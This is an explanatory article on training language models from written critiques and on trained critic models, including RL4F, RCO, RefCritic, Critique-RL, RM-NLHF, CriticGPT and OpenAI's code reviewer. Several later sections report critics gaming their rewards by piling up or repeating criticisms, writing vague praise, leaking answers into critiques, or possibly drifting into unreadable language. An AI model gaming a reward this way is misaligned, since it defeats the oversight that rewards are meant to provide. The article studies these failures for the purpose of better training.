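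$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\right]$$

A wrong answer is a useful example because it shows the model what sort of text gets called incoherent. When someone uses the model, the prompt includes praise, such as a comment that the answer is correct and clear, and the model writes an answer to match. In a second training stage, the model writes new answers to prompts that include praise, then trains on those answers and new comments about them.

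The comments clearly influenced the policy. After the first stage, it solved 68.5% of MATH500 problems when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. But after both stages, the comments had no real advantage over scores. The policy averaged 38.7% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for GRPO, and 47.8% on general reasoning, compared with 47.5% for the best score-based method.

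This is the most direct comparison of comments and scores, and the two performed almost equally. But the comments were mostly general verdicts on correctness, clarity and length, and may not have contained much more information than the scores. Comments that pointed out which step was wrong might have worked better. The result suggests that putting a judgment into words is not enough to help a model learn more from it.

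Training on comments can also cause over-optimisation. When the prompt included praise for conciseness, the policy wrote shorter answers, received more praise for brevity and shortened them again, until training became unstable. Removing comments about length solved the problem.

In the same experiment, a model trained only to write the comments averaged 9.1% on the maths benchmarks, compared with 27.0% for the untrained model. Predicting critiques had helped in Song and colleagues' work, but their critiques were more detailed and the policy was also learning from rewards.

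### Where the methods still use scores

All the training methods above combine language feedback with a numerical rating or a pass/fail check, including the one from the paper whose title describes learning without scalar rewards.

| Method | What the written feedback does | Where a score or check remains |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (Scheurer and colleagues) | Guides revisions | A model rates the revisions, and the best one becomes the training example |
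| Self-distillation and critique prediction (Song and colleagues) | Guides revisions or provides text to predict | First answers and revisions receive rewards |
| SDPO (Hübotter and colleagues) | Changes the probability of each token | A pass/fail check finds the successful attempts to use as feedback |
| GOLF (Huang and colleagues) | Guides revisions of failed answers | Rewards determine when a revision enters training and which ones qualify |
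| MulFeRL (Li and colleagues) | Guides new attempts | A pass/fail check triggers the critique and supplies the reward |
| Feedback-conditional policy (*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*) | Forms part of the prompt | Scores select the praise, and a correctness check filters the questions for the first stage |

*More Than a Score* also separates the critique from the reward, in this case for product recommendations. A simulated customer explains what is wrong with a suggestion, and the model uses the comment to make another. The reward depends on whether the suggestion matches what the real customer chose next. A persuasive but mistaken comment may lead the model to suggest a bad product, but the reward then penalizes that suggestion.

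That protection exists only if the score is more reliable than the critique. For code and maths, a program can often provide such a score. For stories or advice, the score usually comes from a language model, which may be the one that wrote the critique. In GOLF's experiments on chat and writing, one Qwen3 model supplied both the critiques and the scores, so a mistaken preference could affect both in the same way.

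There is much less evidence on human critiques. Only Scheurer and colleagues' experiments used critiques written by people. In those experiments, comparisons did better than critiques alone, and using both produced the best summaries. The later experiments got feedback from programs or language models, so they show what automatic feedback can add to training, but not whether human critiques would have added more.

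## Why train a separate critic, and how is it done?

Most of the critics in those experiments were general-purpose language models not trained to write critiques. Such critiques can be worse than none, especially when a model criticises itself. In an experiment by Akyürek and colleagues, GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of word lists correctly at its first attempt, but only 21.6% after criticising and revising its own answers. With another version of GPT-3, accuracy fell less, to 58.6%. The alternative is to train a second model to write the critiques.

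### Four arguments and their limits

A separate critic can correct a model whose parameters are not public. The critic comments on the model's answer and the model revises it, so the critic's developers need access only to the model's text. Leaving the parameters unchanged also preserves a general-purpose model's other abilities. But this method corrects only one answer at a time. The model must also be able to follow critiques, and Akyürek and colleagues found that only the largest GPT-3 model could.

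A small critic can guide a much larger model. *RL4F* used a critic with 770 million parameters to guide GPT-3, which has more than 200 times as many. The benefit may be small if the large model is already good at the task. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a critic with 7 billion parameters to correct a model with 72 billion. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 79.1% to 80.3%, or about six more problems.

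Ordinary task data are also more plentiful than human critiques. A collection of articles with good summaries can help train a critic even if nobody has criticised a summary of those articles, because a program can check whether a revision moves closer to the good summary. However, a developer could also use the same data to retrain the task model, if they have the access to do so. Xi and colleagues compared the two options on competition maths with Qwen2.5 7B. Reinforcement learning on the task model gave 49.8% accuracy, and adding a trained critic to a fixed task model gave 58.4%. Using a critic takes more computation per question, but even a majority vote over 12 answers from the retrained model reached only 56.8%. SCoRe, which trains a model to correct itself, reached 56.5%.

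The last argument is that a small model can critique far more cheaply than a person, who takes about three minutes to critique a short summary. But training the critic can take a lot of computation. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs 40 comparisons between answers for each training example. With 8,000 examples per critic, a model with 72 billion parameters had to make 320,000 comparisons. Once the critic is trained, each correction also requires a critique and a second answer, which takes more computation than answering once.

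### How RL4F trains a critic

RL4F stands for reinforcement learning for feedback. It has five steps:

1. Developers train the critic to imitate existing critiques. For summaries they had 14,230 training examples with human critiques, and for household plans only 253.
2. The critic reads a task and GPT-3's first answer, and writes a critique.
3. GPT-3 reads the critique and revises its answer. Its parameters never change.
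4. A program compares the revision with a reference answer. The similarity between them is the critic's reward.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes highly rewarded critiques more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the critic of step 1. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat.

Suppose the critic writes that the dishwasher's dispenser is closed. GPT-3 inserts "open dispenser", which matches the reference, so the critic gets a high reward. If the critique is about the soap instead, GPT-3 may add a useless step, and the critic gets a low reward.

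For plans and summaries, the reward is the average of three ROUGE scores, which measure how much wording two texts share:

$$R = \frac{\text{ROUGE-1} + \text{ROUGE-2} + \text{ROUGE-L}}{3}$$

ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. For alphabetical lists, the reward depends on the number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the sorted list:

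$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer list}}$$

A four-word list with one word missing therefore scores 0.75.

The task model receives feedback in words, but the critic learns from a scalar reward, which it can over-optimise. The reward measures only whether the critique brings GPT-3's output closer to the reference, so a false critique can still be rewarded.

### What RL4F achieved

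The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for planning and summarising, and the percentage of lists in exactly the right order for alphabetising. The last row shows how much of the gap between direct refinement and reference critiques RL4F closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{RL4F} - \text{direct refinement}}{\text{reference critiques} - \text{direct refinement}}$$

| Source of critiques | Planning (169 test examples) | Summarising (2,658) | Alphabetising (about 1,000) |
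|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | not reported | not reported | 63.7 |
| Supervised critic (step 1 only) | 19.4 | 53.2 | 38.9 |
| Direct refinement | 15.8 | 54.3 | 65.9 |
| RL4F | 22.1 | 55.1 | 66.1 |
| Reference critiques | 40.7 | 58.3 | 75.9 |
| Share of the gap closed by RL4F | 25% | 20% | 2% |

People wrote the reference critiques for plans and summaries, but a program generated the ones for alphabetising by introducing an error into a sorted list and filling in a sentence such as "The word house is missing." The program made one error at a time, while GPT-3's own lists sometimes contained several, so the supervised critic was trained on the wrong kinds of mistake. In one case it marked "melted" as misplaced in a list that was already in order. Its critiques lowered GPT-3's accuracy by about 25 points.

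Reinforcement learning repaired this damage and raised accuracy by 27 points, but that was only 0.2 points better than direct refinement, or about two lists in a thousand. Repeating the critique several times fixed up to seven more lists, while repeating direct refinement fixed no more and sometimes scrambled correct ones.

The share of the gap closed also depends on the similarity measure. In planning it ranges from 0% on ROUGE-2 to 39% on BLEURT, a learned measure meant to capture meaning, and in summarising from 8% on BLEURT to 51% on ROUGE-2. On nearly every measure, most of the advantage of human critiques remained. Shared wording is also a crude reward, since a plan with the step "flip up the lid of the compartment" would get little credit if the reference used "open dispenser".

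A larger critic might have done better. Akyürek and colleagues tested three critics with between 60 and 770 million parameters on the planning task, and results improved with critic size under RL4F but not under supervised training alone.

### Rewarding critiques that lead to preferred revisions

Many requests have no single reference answer. Yu and colleagues therefore reward a critique if a judge prefers the revisions it leads to. Their method, RCO (Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization), takes one first answer and has the critic write four critiques of it. The task model writes five revisions from each critique. A judge then compares every revision with the first answer twice, swapping their order because judges can favour whichever comes first. A critique's utility is its average result:

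$$U(c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s(y_j, y_0)$$

Here $y_0$ is the first answer, $y_1, \dots, y_M$ are the revisions, and $s$ is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the first answer.

Training then adjusts how likely the critic is to write each of the $N$ critiques, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(c_i)}{p(c_i)} + \log Z - \frac{U(c_i)}{\beta}\right)^2, \qquad Z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{U(c_i)/\beta}$$

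where $p$ is the original critic, $p_\theta$ is the critic in training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the rewards count. Suppose four critiques of a dishwasher plan have utilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The loss is zero when the critic is 1.9 times as likely as before to write the best critique, 0.86 times as likely to write each middling one, and 0.38 times as likely to write the worst.

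Adding the same amount to all four utilities would change nothing, because $Z$ would cancel it out. A critic therefore gets no credit for improvements that the task model would make whatever the critique said. This is useful because the utility compares revisions with the first answer, not with direct refinement.

The table shows results for critics based on LLaMA-3 8B, averaged over five task models. GPT-4 judged the preferences, and the other columns give the accuracy of the revised answers.

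| Source of critiques | Preferred to first answer | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct refinement) | 72.6% | 54.4% | 22.9% | 29.6% |
| Untrained critic | 75.8% | 58.1% | 25.4% | 25.5% |
| Critic trained on preferences between critiques | 72.9% | 60.8% | 21.9% | 25.8% |
| RCO | 84.3% | 71.0% | 32.3% | 30.1% |
| Untrained LLaMA-3 70B critic | 82.2% | 76.1% | 36.9% | 30.3% |

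RCO beat direct refinement clearly in maths but barely in science. It beat a critic almost nine times its size when judged by GPT-4's preferences, but not on any of the three accuracy measures. Because the training reward came from a judge's preferences, accuracy is the safer guide to how much the critic improved.

The third row shows the results of a more obvious approach, in which a judge compares the critiques themselves and the critic learns to write the kind the judge prefers. (OpenAI's code critic, CriticGPT, was also trained with RLHF.) In GPT-4's comparisons, this approach barely improved on direct refinement. Its critiques tended to be thorough but vague in their advice, while RCO's more often gave steps that the task model could follow.

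People's opinions of critiques can be equally misleading. Human evaluators compared RCO's critiques of 200 answers with those of two rivals. RCO's critiques won 66% of the comparisons and lost 15.5% against the 70B model, but won only 38% and lost 29.5% against the critic trained on preferences between critiques. When the evaluators compared the revisions, RCO led both rivals by about 20 points, so the 70B model's critiques were about as useful as the other rival's, despite being much less popular.

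### Rewarding correct judgments as well

A critic has to leave correct answers alone, and its critiques of wrong answers have to help the model fix them. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic on about 10,000 examples from a stronger model, then tested it on answers to AIME 2025 problems. It judged 80.6% of them correctly, compared with 51.8% for the untrained model, but its critiques raised the task model's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%.

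The 80.6% is less impressive than it looks, because a critic that rejected every answer would have been right about 86% of the time if the tested answers were wrong as often as the task model's answers usually are. Tang and colleagues also found that the critic often reached correct verdicts by poor reasoning, and that its advice was vague or just restated the problem.

RefCritic adds reinforcement learning with two rewards:

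$$R = R_{\text{judge}} + \lambda R_{\text{revise}}$$

$R_{\text{judge}}$ is 1 if the critic judges the answer correctly and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{revise}}$ is the fraction of eight revisions that are correct, but it counts only if the first answer was wrong and the critic judged it wrong. Generating revisions takes a lot of compute, so training used only $R_{\text{judge}}$ for the first 600 steps ($\lambda = 0$) and both rewards for the next 300 ($\lambda = 1$). The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B after one round of critique and revision.

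| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic (first answer) | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Supervised only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then 600 steps on judgment | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Then 300 more steps on judgment | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Or 300 more steps on judgment and revision | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

Rewarding revisions helped on all three tests, but judgment rewards alone produced between 76% and 86% of the total gain. One reason may be that the task model revises only the answers that the critic rejects, so better verdicts lead it to retry more of its wrong answers and keep more of its correct ones. The critic also learned to reason at greater length, from about 500 tokens per critique to 3,500, which reduces its compute advantage.

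The critic's verdicts are useful even without its comments. Tang and colleagues had a 14B critic discard answers it judged wrong before a majority vote. With 32 answers per question, this raised the accuracy of QwQ, a stronger 32B model, by 1.5 points.

### Why revisions alone are a poor reward

Xi and colleagues examined what goes wrong when the reward depends only on the revision. They tried three versions on school maths problems:

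| Reward | Wrong answer fixed | Right answer kept | Wrong answer not fixed | Right answer spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the revision | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Bonus for corrections | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative. It protected right answers but did little to get wrong ones fixed. For any given first answer, these two rewards differ only by a constant. With the third reward, the critic became too aggressive and caused the task model to change many right answers as well as wrong ones.

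A calculation shows why the bonus encourages this. Suppose that asking for a change fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 30% of right ones. To maximise the first reward, the critic should ask for a change only if the answer is more likely wrong than right. To maximise the third, it should ask whenever the chance of an error is above one in six, because a spoiled answer lowers the reward by only 0.2.

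The first reward doesn't have this flaw, since correct revisions are what users want, but it trains the critic's judgment too indirectly. A critic that correctly spots an error gets no reward if the task model fails to fix it, and one that wrongly approves an answer loses no reward if the task model would have failed anyway. In all three experiments, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other.

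Critique-RL therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 for a correct verdict on the first answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In the second, its reward is

$$R = r_{\text{revision}} + \beta_1 r_{\text{verdict}} - \beta_2 \mathrm{KL}$$

where the KL term penalises the critic for moving too far from where it ended the first stage. The verdict still counts in the second stage, so the critic can't improve its advice by giving up its judgment.

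With Qwen2.5 7B as both critic and task model, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 58.4% on competition maths and from 75.7% to 87.7% on school maths, but only from 63.4% to 65.8% on AQuA, a multiple-choice maths test. CTRL, an earlier method that rewards only revisions, reached 53.9%, 81.4% and 65.0%. So rewarding only revisions works much better than using no critic, though not as well as the newer method. On the smaller Qwen2.5 3B, removing the first stage lowered accuracy on competition maths only from 48.6% to 47.6%.

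These comparisons leave out direct refinement, which may account for some of the improvement. The task model had also been trained to follow critiques before the experiment, unlike the closed models that Akyürek and colleagues had in mind.

Both RefCritic and Critique-RL need a way to check which answers are right. For news summaries, Xi and colleagues used a reward model in place of an answer key. Critique-RL raised the summaries' average score from 19.7 to 20.8, while an untrained critic raised it to 19.9. But the same reward model supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the summaries improved or the critic was over-optimised for that reward model.

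### Crediting the right critique for the right model

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* describes experiments that changed either the critic or the task model while keeping the other fixed. A judge rated larger critics' comments more highly, but the revisions based on them were hardly better on average. Given identical critiques, larger task models followed them more closely and improved their outputs more.

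In the paper's proposed reward, TAIScore, a judge reads the request, first answer, critique and revision together. The judge checks whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the task model acted on it and whether that aspect of the answer improved, then gives a score from 1 to 10. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way produced better results on creative writing and research reports than an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic. The judge is still a language model, so the critic may learn the judge's preferences.

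A critic that suits one task model may stop suiting it as the task model learns. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, found that a frozen critic became less useful as the policy's coarse mistakes gave way to subtle ones. Their method, ECHO, trains both together. The critic's reward depends on the score before a revision ($s_0$) and after it ($s_1$), with a small constant $\eta$ to keep it finite:

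$$R = \ln\frac{1 - s_0 + \eta}{1 - s_1 + \eta}$$

If $\eta$ is negligible, an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about twelve times as much reward as one from 0.10 to 0.15. This encourages the critic to keep looking for faults in answers that are nearly right. On four tasks that included online shopping and simulated science experiments, Qwen3 4B averaged 77.9 with ECHO and 70.6 with GRPO. That difference includes the effect of having critiques at all, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of updating the critic.

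*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* also trains the two models in turn, which raised Qwen3 8B from 72.3 to 76.7 on WritingBench. Retraining the critic makes sense for a developer who is already training a policy. For someone correcting a closed model, however, an update by the provider could make the critic less effective.

### Rewarding likeness to human critiques

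The rewards described so far ignore what a person would have said about the answer. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use human critiques as the standard. They train judges that compare two answers, critique both and then choose the better one. The usual reward for such a judge depends on whether it chooses correctly, which it can do half the time by guessing.

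As a result, many correct choices come with bad reasons. In one example, a judge correctly preferred one account of the French Revolution but praised both as factually accurate, although a human reviewer had found errors in the one it rejected. The critique was flawed in 26% of correct choices for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised model with 7 billion parameters.

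The solution, RM-NLHF, compares the judge's critique with a human one. Another model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the main points from both. It then calculates their F1 similarity from precision $P$, the share of the judge's points that the human also made, and recall $Q$, the share of the human's points that the judge found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P + Q}$$

The reward is 0 for a wrong choice and 1 for a correct one, plus a bonus of up to 1 if $F_1$ is above 0.5. Output in an invalid format gets −1. Suppose the human made two points. If the judge makes four points, including those two, its $F_1$ is 0.67 and it earns the bonus. If it makes eight, including those two, its $F_1$ falls to 0.4 and it gets no bonus.

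Wang and colleagues first rewarded the judge for recall alone, and it learned to pile up criticisms, which increased the chance of including the right ones. Using $F_1$ stopped that, but after long training the judge began repeating the same critique many times. Its similarity rewards rose while it made fewer correct choices, which is over-optimisation. The researchers then told GPT-5 mini to check for repetition first.

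Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training examples had human critiques. The researchers trained a second model to predict the bonus for the rest, and they kept updating it during training because a frozen version became less accurate.

With the bonus, a 7B judge averaged 63.4% accuracy across seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without it. (The paper reports 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) Ordinary reward models with 8 billion parameters did better, at 65.7–68.7%. The judge's critiques seem to have improved more than its choices. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised code using the critiques, 87.2% of the programs passed their tests, compared with 82.3% using critiques from a judge trained only on its choices.

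Rewarding a critic for matching human critiques can penalize it for finding a real fault that the human reviewer missed, because the extra criticism lowers its precision. Training mainly on this reward would do little to make the critic better than the people it imitates.

### Vague critiques, leaked answers and drifting language

Critics can earn rewards without writing informative critiques. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the judge trained only on its choices relied on generic praise such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful". The judge trained with human critiques more often used words like "incorrect" and "unrelated", and it used almost three times as many different adjectives and verbs.

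A critic can just as easily write vague criticism. Some of RL4F's critiques of summaries contained little more than a statement that the answer was wrong and should be fixed, which is nearly the same as the "Improve the answer" prompt used in direct refinement. A capable task model may still improve its answer after reading such a critique, and a reward based on the revision then credits the critic.

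A critic can also go too far the other way, solving the problem itself and writing the solution into the critique, so the task model only has to copy it. A user who wants a correct answer may not mind, but the critic then has to be able to do the task, so the argument for using a small critic to steer a large model no longer holds. Tang and colleagues removed critiques that risked revealing the solution from their supervised examples, but their reinforcement learning reward doesn't penalize such critiques.

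Such a penalty is possible. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a helper that rewrites questions to make them easier for another model to solve. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} - \lambda R_{\text{leak}}$$

To detect leaks, a judge model calculates how predictable the correct answer is before and after the rewriting, and the penalty applies if predictability rises by more than a set amount. The same test could work for critics, but the threshold would have to be chosen carefully because a good explanation of an error also makes the correct answer more predictable.

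Leaks are common even when nobody has trained a critic to produce them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 60 of its training environments revealed some form of the reference answer, most often through feedback text. In one set of programming tasks, each failed attempt returned the names and results of all the hidden tests. To stop the leaks, the developers replaced informative feedback with only correctness, scores and counts.

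Finally, a critic's language can drift from its ordinary meaning, because a reward based on revisions would favour any string of words that made the task model improve, even if it made no sense to a person. Akyürek and colleagues saw little sign of this. Nearly all the critiques of plans and lists were grammatical, perhaps because GPT-3 responds best to natural language, though the researchers did not measure drift systematically.

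Grammatical critiques can still be false or irrelevant. For a plan to turn on a computer, RL4F's critic wrote that one has to press the power switch before relaxing. The plan already had those steps in that order, and GPT-3 responded by moving them. A person reading that critique could have spotted the mistake at once, but not if the critic had learned to write in a code that people can't understand.

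## How do model-written critiques compare with those of paid reviewers?

The critics in the previous section wrote for another model, but Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI built one in 2022 to help human reviewers. In their main experiment, paid reviewers listed every fault they could find in summaries of long texts. Some also saw eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. These reviewers listed about 50% more faults than those without help and took only slightly longer. They found fault with 78% of the summaries the model had written itself, compared with 54% for unaided reviewers.

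To check whether people accept any criticism a model offers, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they saw the model's critiques. The summary writers judged 73% of the unassisted reviewers' critiques valid, compared with 71% of the assisted reviewers'. The model's critiques therefore made reviewers more thorough without making them noticeably less accurate.

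Many of the extra faults were minor, and raters still found human critiques helpful considerably more often than the model's. Checking a summary also takes a person only about ten minutes, so the task was already fairly easy without a critic's help.

### Detecting a fault and explaining it

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can explain every fault it can detect. They compared two ways of choosing between answers to the same question. In one, the model predicted which of two answers was less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, it criticised both answers, and people judged how serious the criticisms were. For summaries, the model's predictions picked better answers than its critiques did, and the gap showed no sign of closing in larger models. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) took this to mean that models can detect some problems they can't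 or don't express.

Another explanation is that a model can predict correctly without identifying a fault. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise a summary writer's style and guess how careful that person usually is. On addition and reading comprehension, though, critiques did better than predictions.

Later work on code found many of these reverse cases. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict whether someone had planted a bug in a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest model was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's yes-or-no verdict how much its critiques leave out.

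### Training CriticGPT on planted bugs

The critic in that paper was CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. The training had three steps:

1. A contractor edits a ChatGPT answer to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also runs an existing critic on the code and checks that it misses the bug at least once in three attempts.
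2. The same contractor rates four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug.
3. RLHF trains the critic on these ratings, through a reward model that predicts them.

Planting bugs gives the raters something definite to check. They agreed fairly well on whether a critique mentioned a known bug, but often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

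The drawback of planted bugs is that they differ from the mistakes models make on their own. They were more severe on average and harder to spot, and CriticGPT learned not to report several types of error that were rarely planted.

McAleese and colleagues also added a search that runs each time the critic is used. It generates 28 critiques of the same code and keeps the one with the highest value of

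$$r + \lambda n$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of comments in the critique, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours longer critiques. At the usual setting, CriticGPT made about four comments per answer.

### CriticGPT against contractors

The human critiques came from the contractors who supplied ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each critique, and could run the code and look things up. Contractors from the same pool then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and nobody rated their own.

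On planted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, caught far more of the bugs than the contractors did. The table gives the results for naturally occurring errors, with each tie counted as half a win.

| Comparison | Won by the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor | 62.8% |
| Contractor helped by CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% |
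| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The paper reports 69% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the conventional 95% intervals. A 95% interval for the first figure would run from about 58% to 67%, still clearly above half.

McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques and found that the contractors did worse than the model mainly because they made fewer comments. The contractors also lacked knowledge of particular software libraries, and some of the bugs were hard. Better reviewers surely exist, as the paper acknowledges, but these were the people OpenAI was paying to check ChatGPT's code.

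### What the preference rate measures

In 63% of comparisons, raters gave CriticGPT's critique a higher overall mark than the contractor's. This figure doesn't measure the share of bugs CriticGPT found or the share of its comments that were true. Raters weighed accuracy, completeness, brevity and style together, so a critique containing a false claim could win if it also caught a serious bug that the contractor had missed.

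The "naturally occurring" errors in the test were ones that a person had already noticed and described, so they were easier for people to find than a random sample would be. This makes CriticGPT's lead over the paid reviewers more impressive, but the test didn't measure how well either finds errors that everyone has missed.

The critiques people prefer also don't always lead to the best revisions, as Yu and colleagues found. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This appears to be the 60.4% from the table, which measures how often raters preferred the aided critique, so it doesn't show that aided reviewers judged the code correctly more often.

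In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues directly tested whether critiques help people identify a correct solution. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, only one of which worked, and had 20 minutes to pick it without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. The researchers had needed many samples from the model to find wrong solutions that could fool people, and a single critique usually couldn't expose the errors.

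CriticGPT also found faults in ChatGPT training data that one reviewer had rated "flawless", although most of these answers weren't code. When it reported a problem, a contractor rechecked the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers who rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% comes only from answers it had already flagged, and a reviewer who has just read a criticism may be more likely to agree with it. Even so, CriticGPT found hundreds of errors that would otherwise have stayed in the data.

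### Invented bugs and mixed teams

Wang and colleagues measured precision and recall against a human critique, but both can also be measured against the real errors. If a program has four bugs and a critic reports ten, of which three are real, the critic's precision is 30% (three of its ten findings) and its recall is 75% (three of the four bugs). Reporting more suspected bugs usually raises recall and lowers precision. Throughout their project, McAleese and colleagues found that the critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

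CriticGPT's critiques contained nonexistent bugs and trivial objections much more often than the contractors' critiques, though less often than ChatGPT's. In one published example, its critique correctly identified that a function meant to restrict access to one folder could be made to open files elsewhere. The critique also listed as a problem that the function could only read files, although the task required only reading.

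People can filter out such comments. In the mixed teams, a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it as needed. Contractors often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often rewrote comments or added new ones. The teams' critiques were more complete than those of contractors working alone. They were about as complete as CriticGPT's own critiques and contained fewer invented bugs.

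OpenAI planned to use such critics to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained on those ratings would write better code. They note that a critic can remove some human biases and introduce others, and a consistent bias in the ratings would carry over into the model.

### A code reviewer in daily use

CriticGPT commented on short, isolated pieces of code. OpenAI's later code reviewer can search a whole codebase and run programs. It reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers check before adding them to a codebase. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. At the CriticGPT contractors' pace of 50 minutes each, reviewing them would take over 10,000 people working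 eight-hour days. The reviewer also checks every pull request within OpenAI.

The model reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Multiplying 36% by 46% wouldn't give the proportion of pull requests that improved, because the first is a share of pull requests and the second is a share of comments. The reviewer may also have missed bugs in the 64% it didn't comment on.

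Some of that silence is deliberate. Trębacz and colleagues accepted lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Their rule is to report a finding only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. With $p$ as the probability that the finding is correct, its value is

$$V = pS - C - (1-p)F$$

where $S$ is the cost that a correct finding saves, $C$ is the cost of checking it, and $F$ is the additional harm done by a false alarm. The minutes in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

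| Finding | $p$ | $S$ | $C$ | $F$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious bug, quick to check | 50% | 120 | 10 | 20 | +40 |
| The same, but less certain | 20% | 120 | 10 | 20 | −2 |
| Serious bug that takes an hour to check | 50% | 120 | 60 | 20 | −10 |
| Minor fault | 80% | 15 | 10 | 20 | −2 |

Setting $V$ to zero gives the lowest probability at which a finding is worth reporting:

$$p = \frac{C + F}{S + F}$$

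The threshold for the serious bug that is quick to check is 30/140, or about 21%. If the bug could waste 100 hours instead of two, the threshold would be only 0.5%, so a reviewer should mention even a remote chance of such a bug.

Checking a comment can take longer than expected. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) described several occasions when a comment on her code looked wrong and she found it was right only after an hour of investigation. A busier developer might have dismissed these comments.

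### Why a critic for training can raise more false alarms

When a critic supplies rewards during training, no person checks its findings, so $C$ is close to zero. A single false alarm also does little harm. If $F$ is 5 minutes and $S$ is still 120, the threshold falls from 21% to 4%, so the critic can flag problems that are much less likely to be real. Trębacz and colleagues therefore let their training checks be over-sensitive. These checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the developer intended.

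Under GRPO, a false alarm doesn't affect training if it penalizes every answer to a question equally, because the penalty cancels out. A critic that wrongly objects to one style of code is more harmful, because the model learns to avoid that style. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could become overly cautious or write stilted code. They therefore treat training a reviewer for people as a separate task.

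### Does a code change prove that the comment was right?

The rate at which authors act on comments is only a rough measure of precision. An author may follow a mistaken comment because that is quicker than arguing, or may postpone fixing a real bug. Expert judgment is also imperfect. Trębacz said that even the very experienced engineers OpenAI hired found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain.

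The gap between 46% and 53% is also ambiguous. The reviewer may be worse at criticising Codex's code, or people may take less care over code they didn't write. There is some reason to believe the first explanation, because Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model and may share blind spots. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer found more of the known issues in human-written code than in Codex's. But people had confirmed all of those issues beforehand, so the tests didn't count any new issues the reviewer found.

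Using a model to review its own work is already common. In a survey reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 47% of engineers and engineering leaders said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey, and OpenAI was likewise reporting on its own product.

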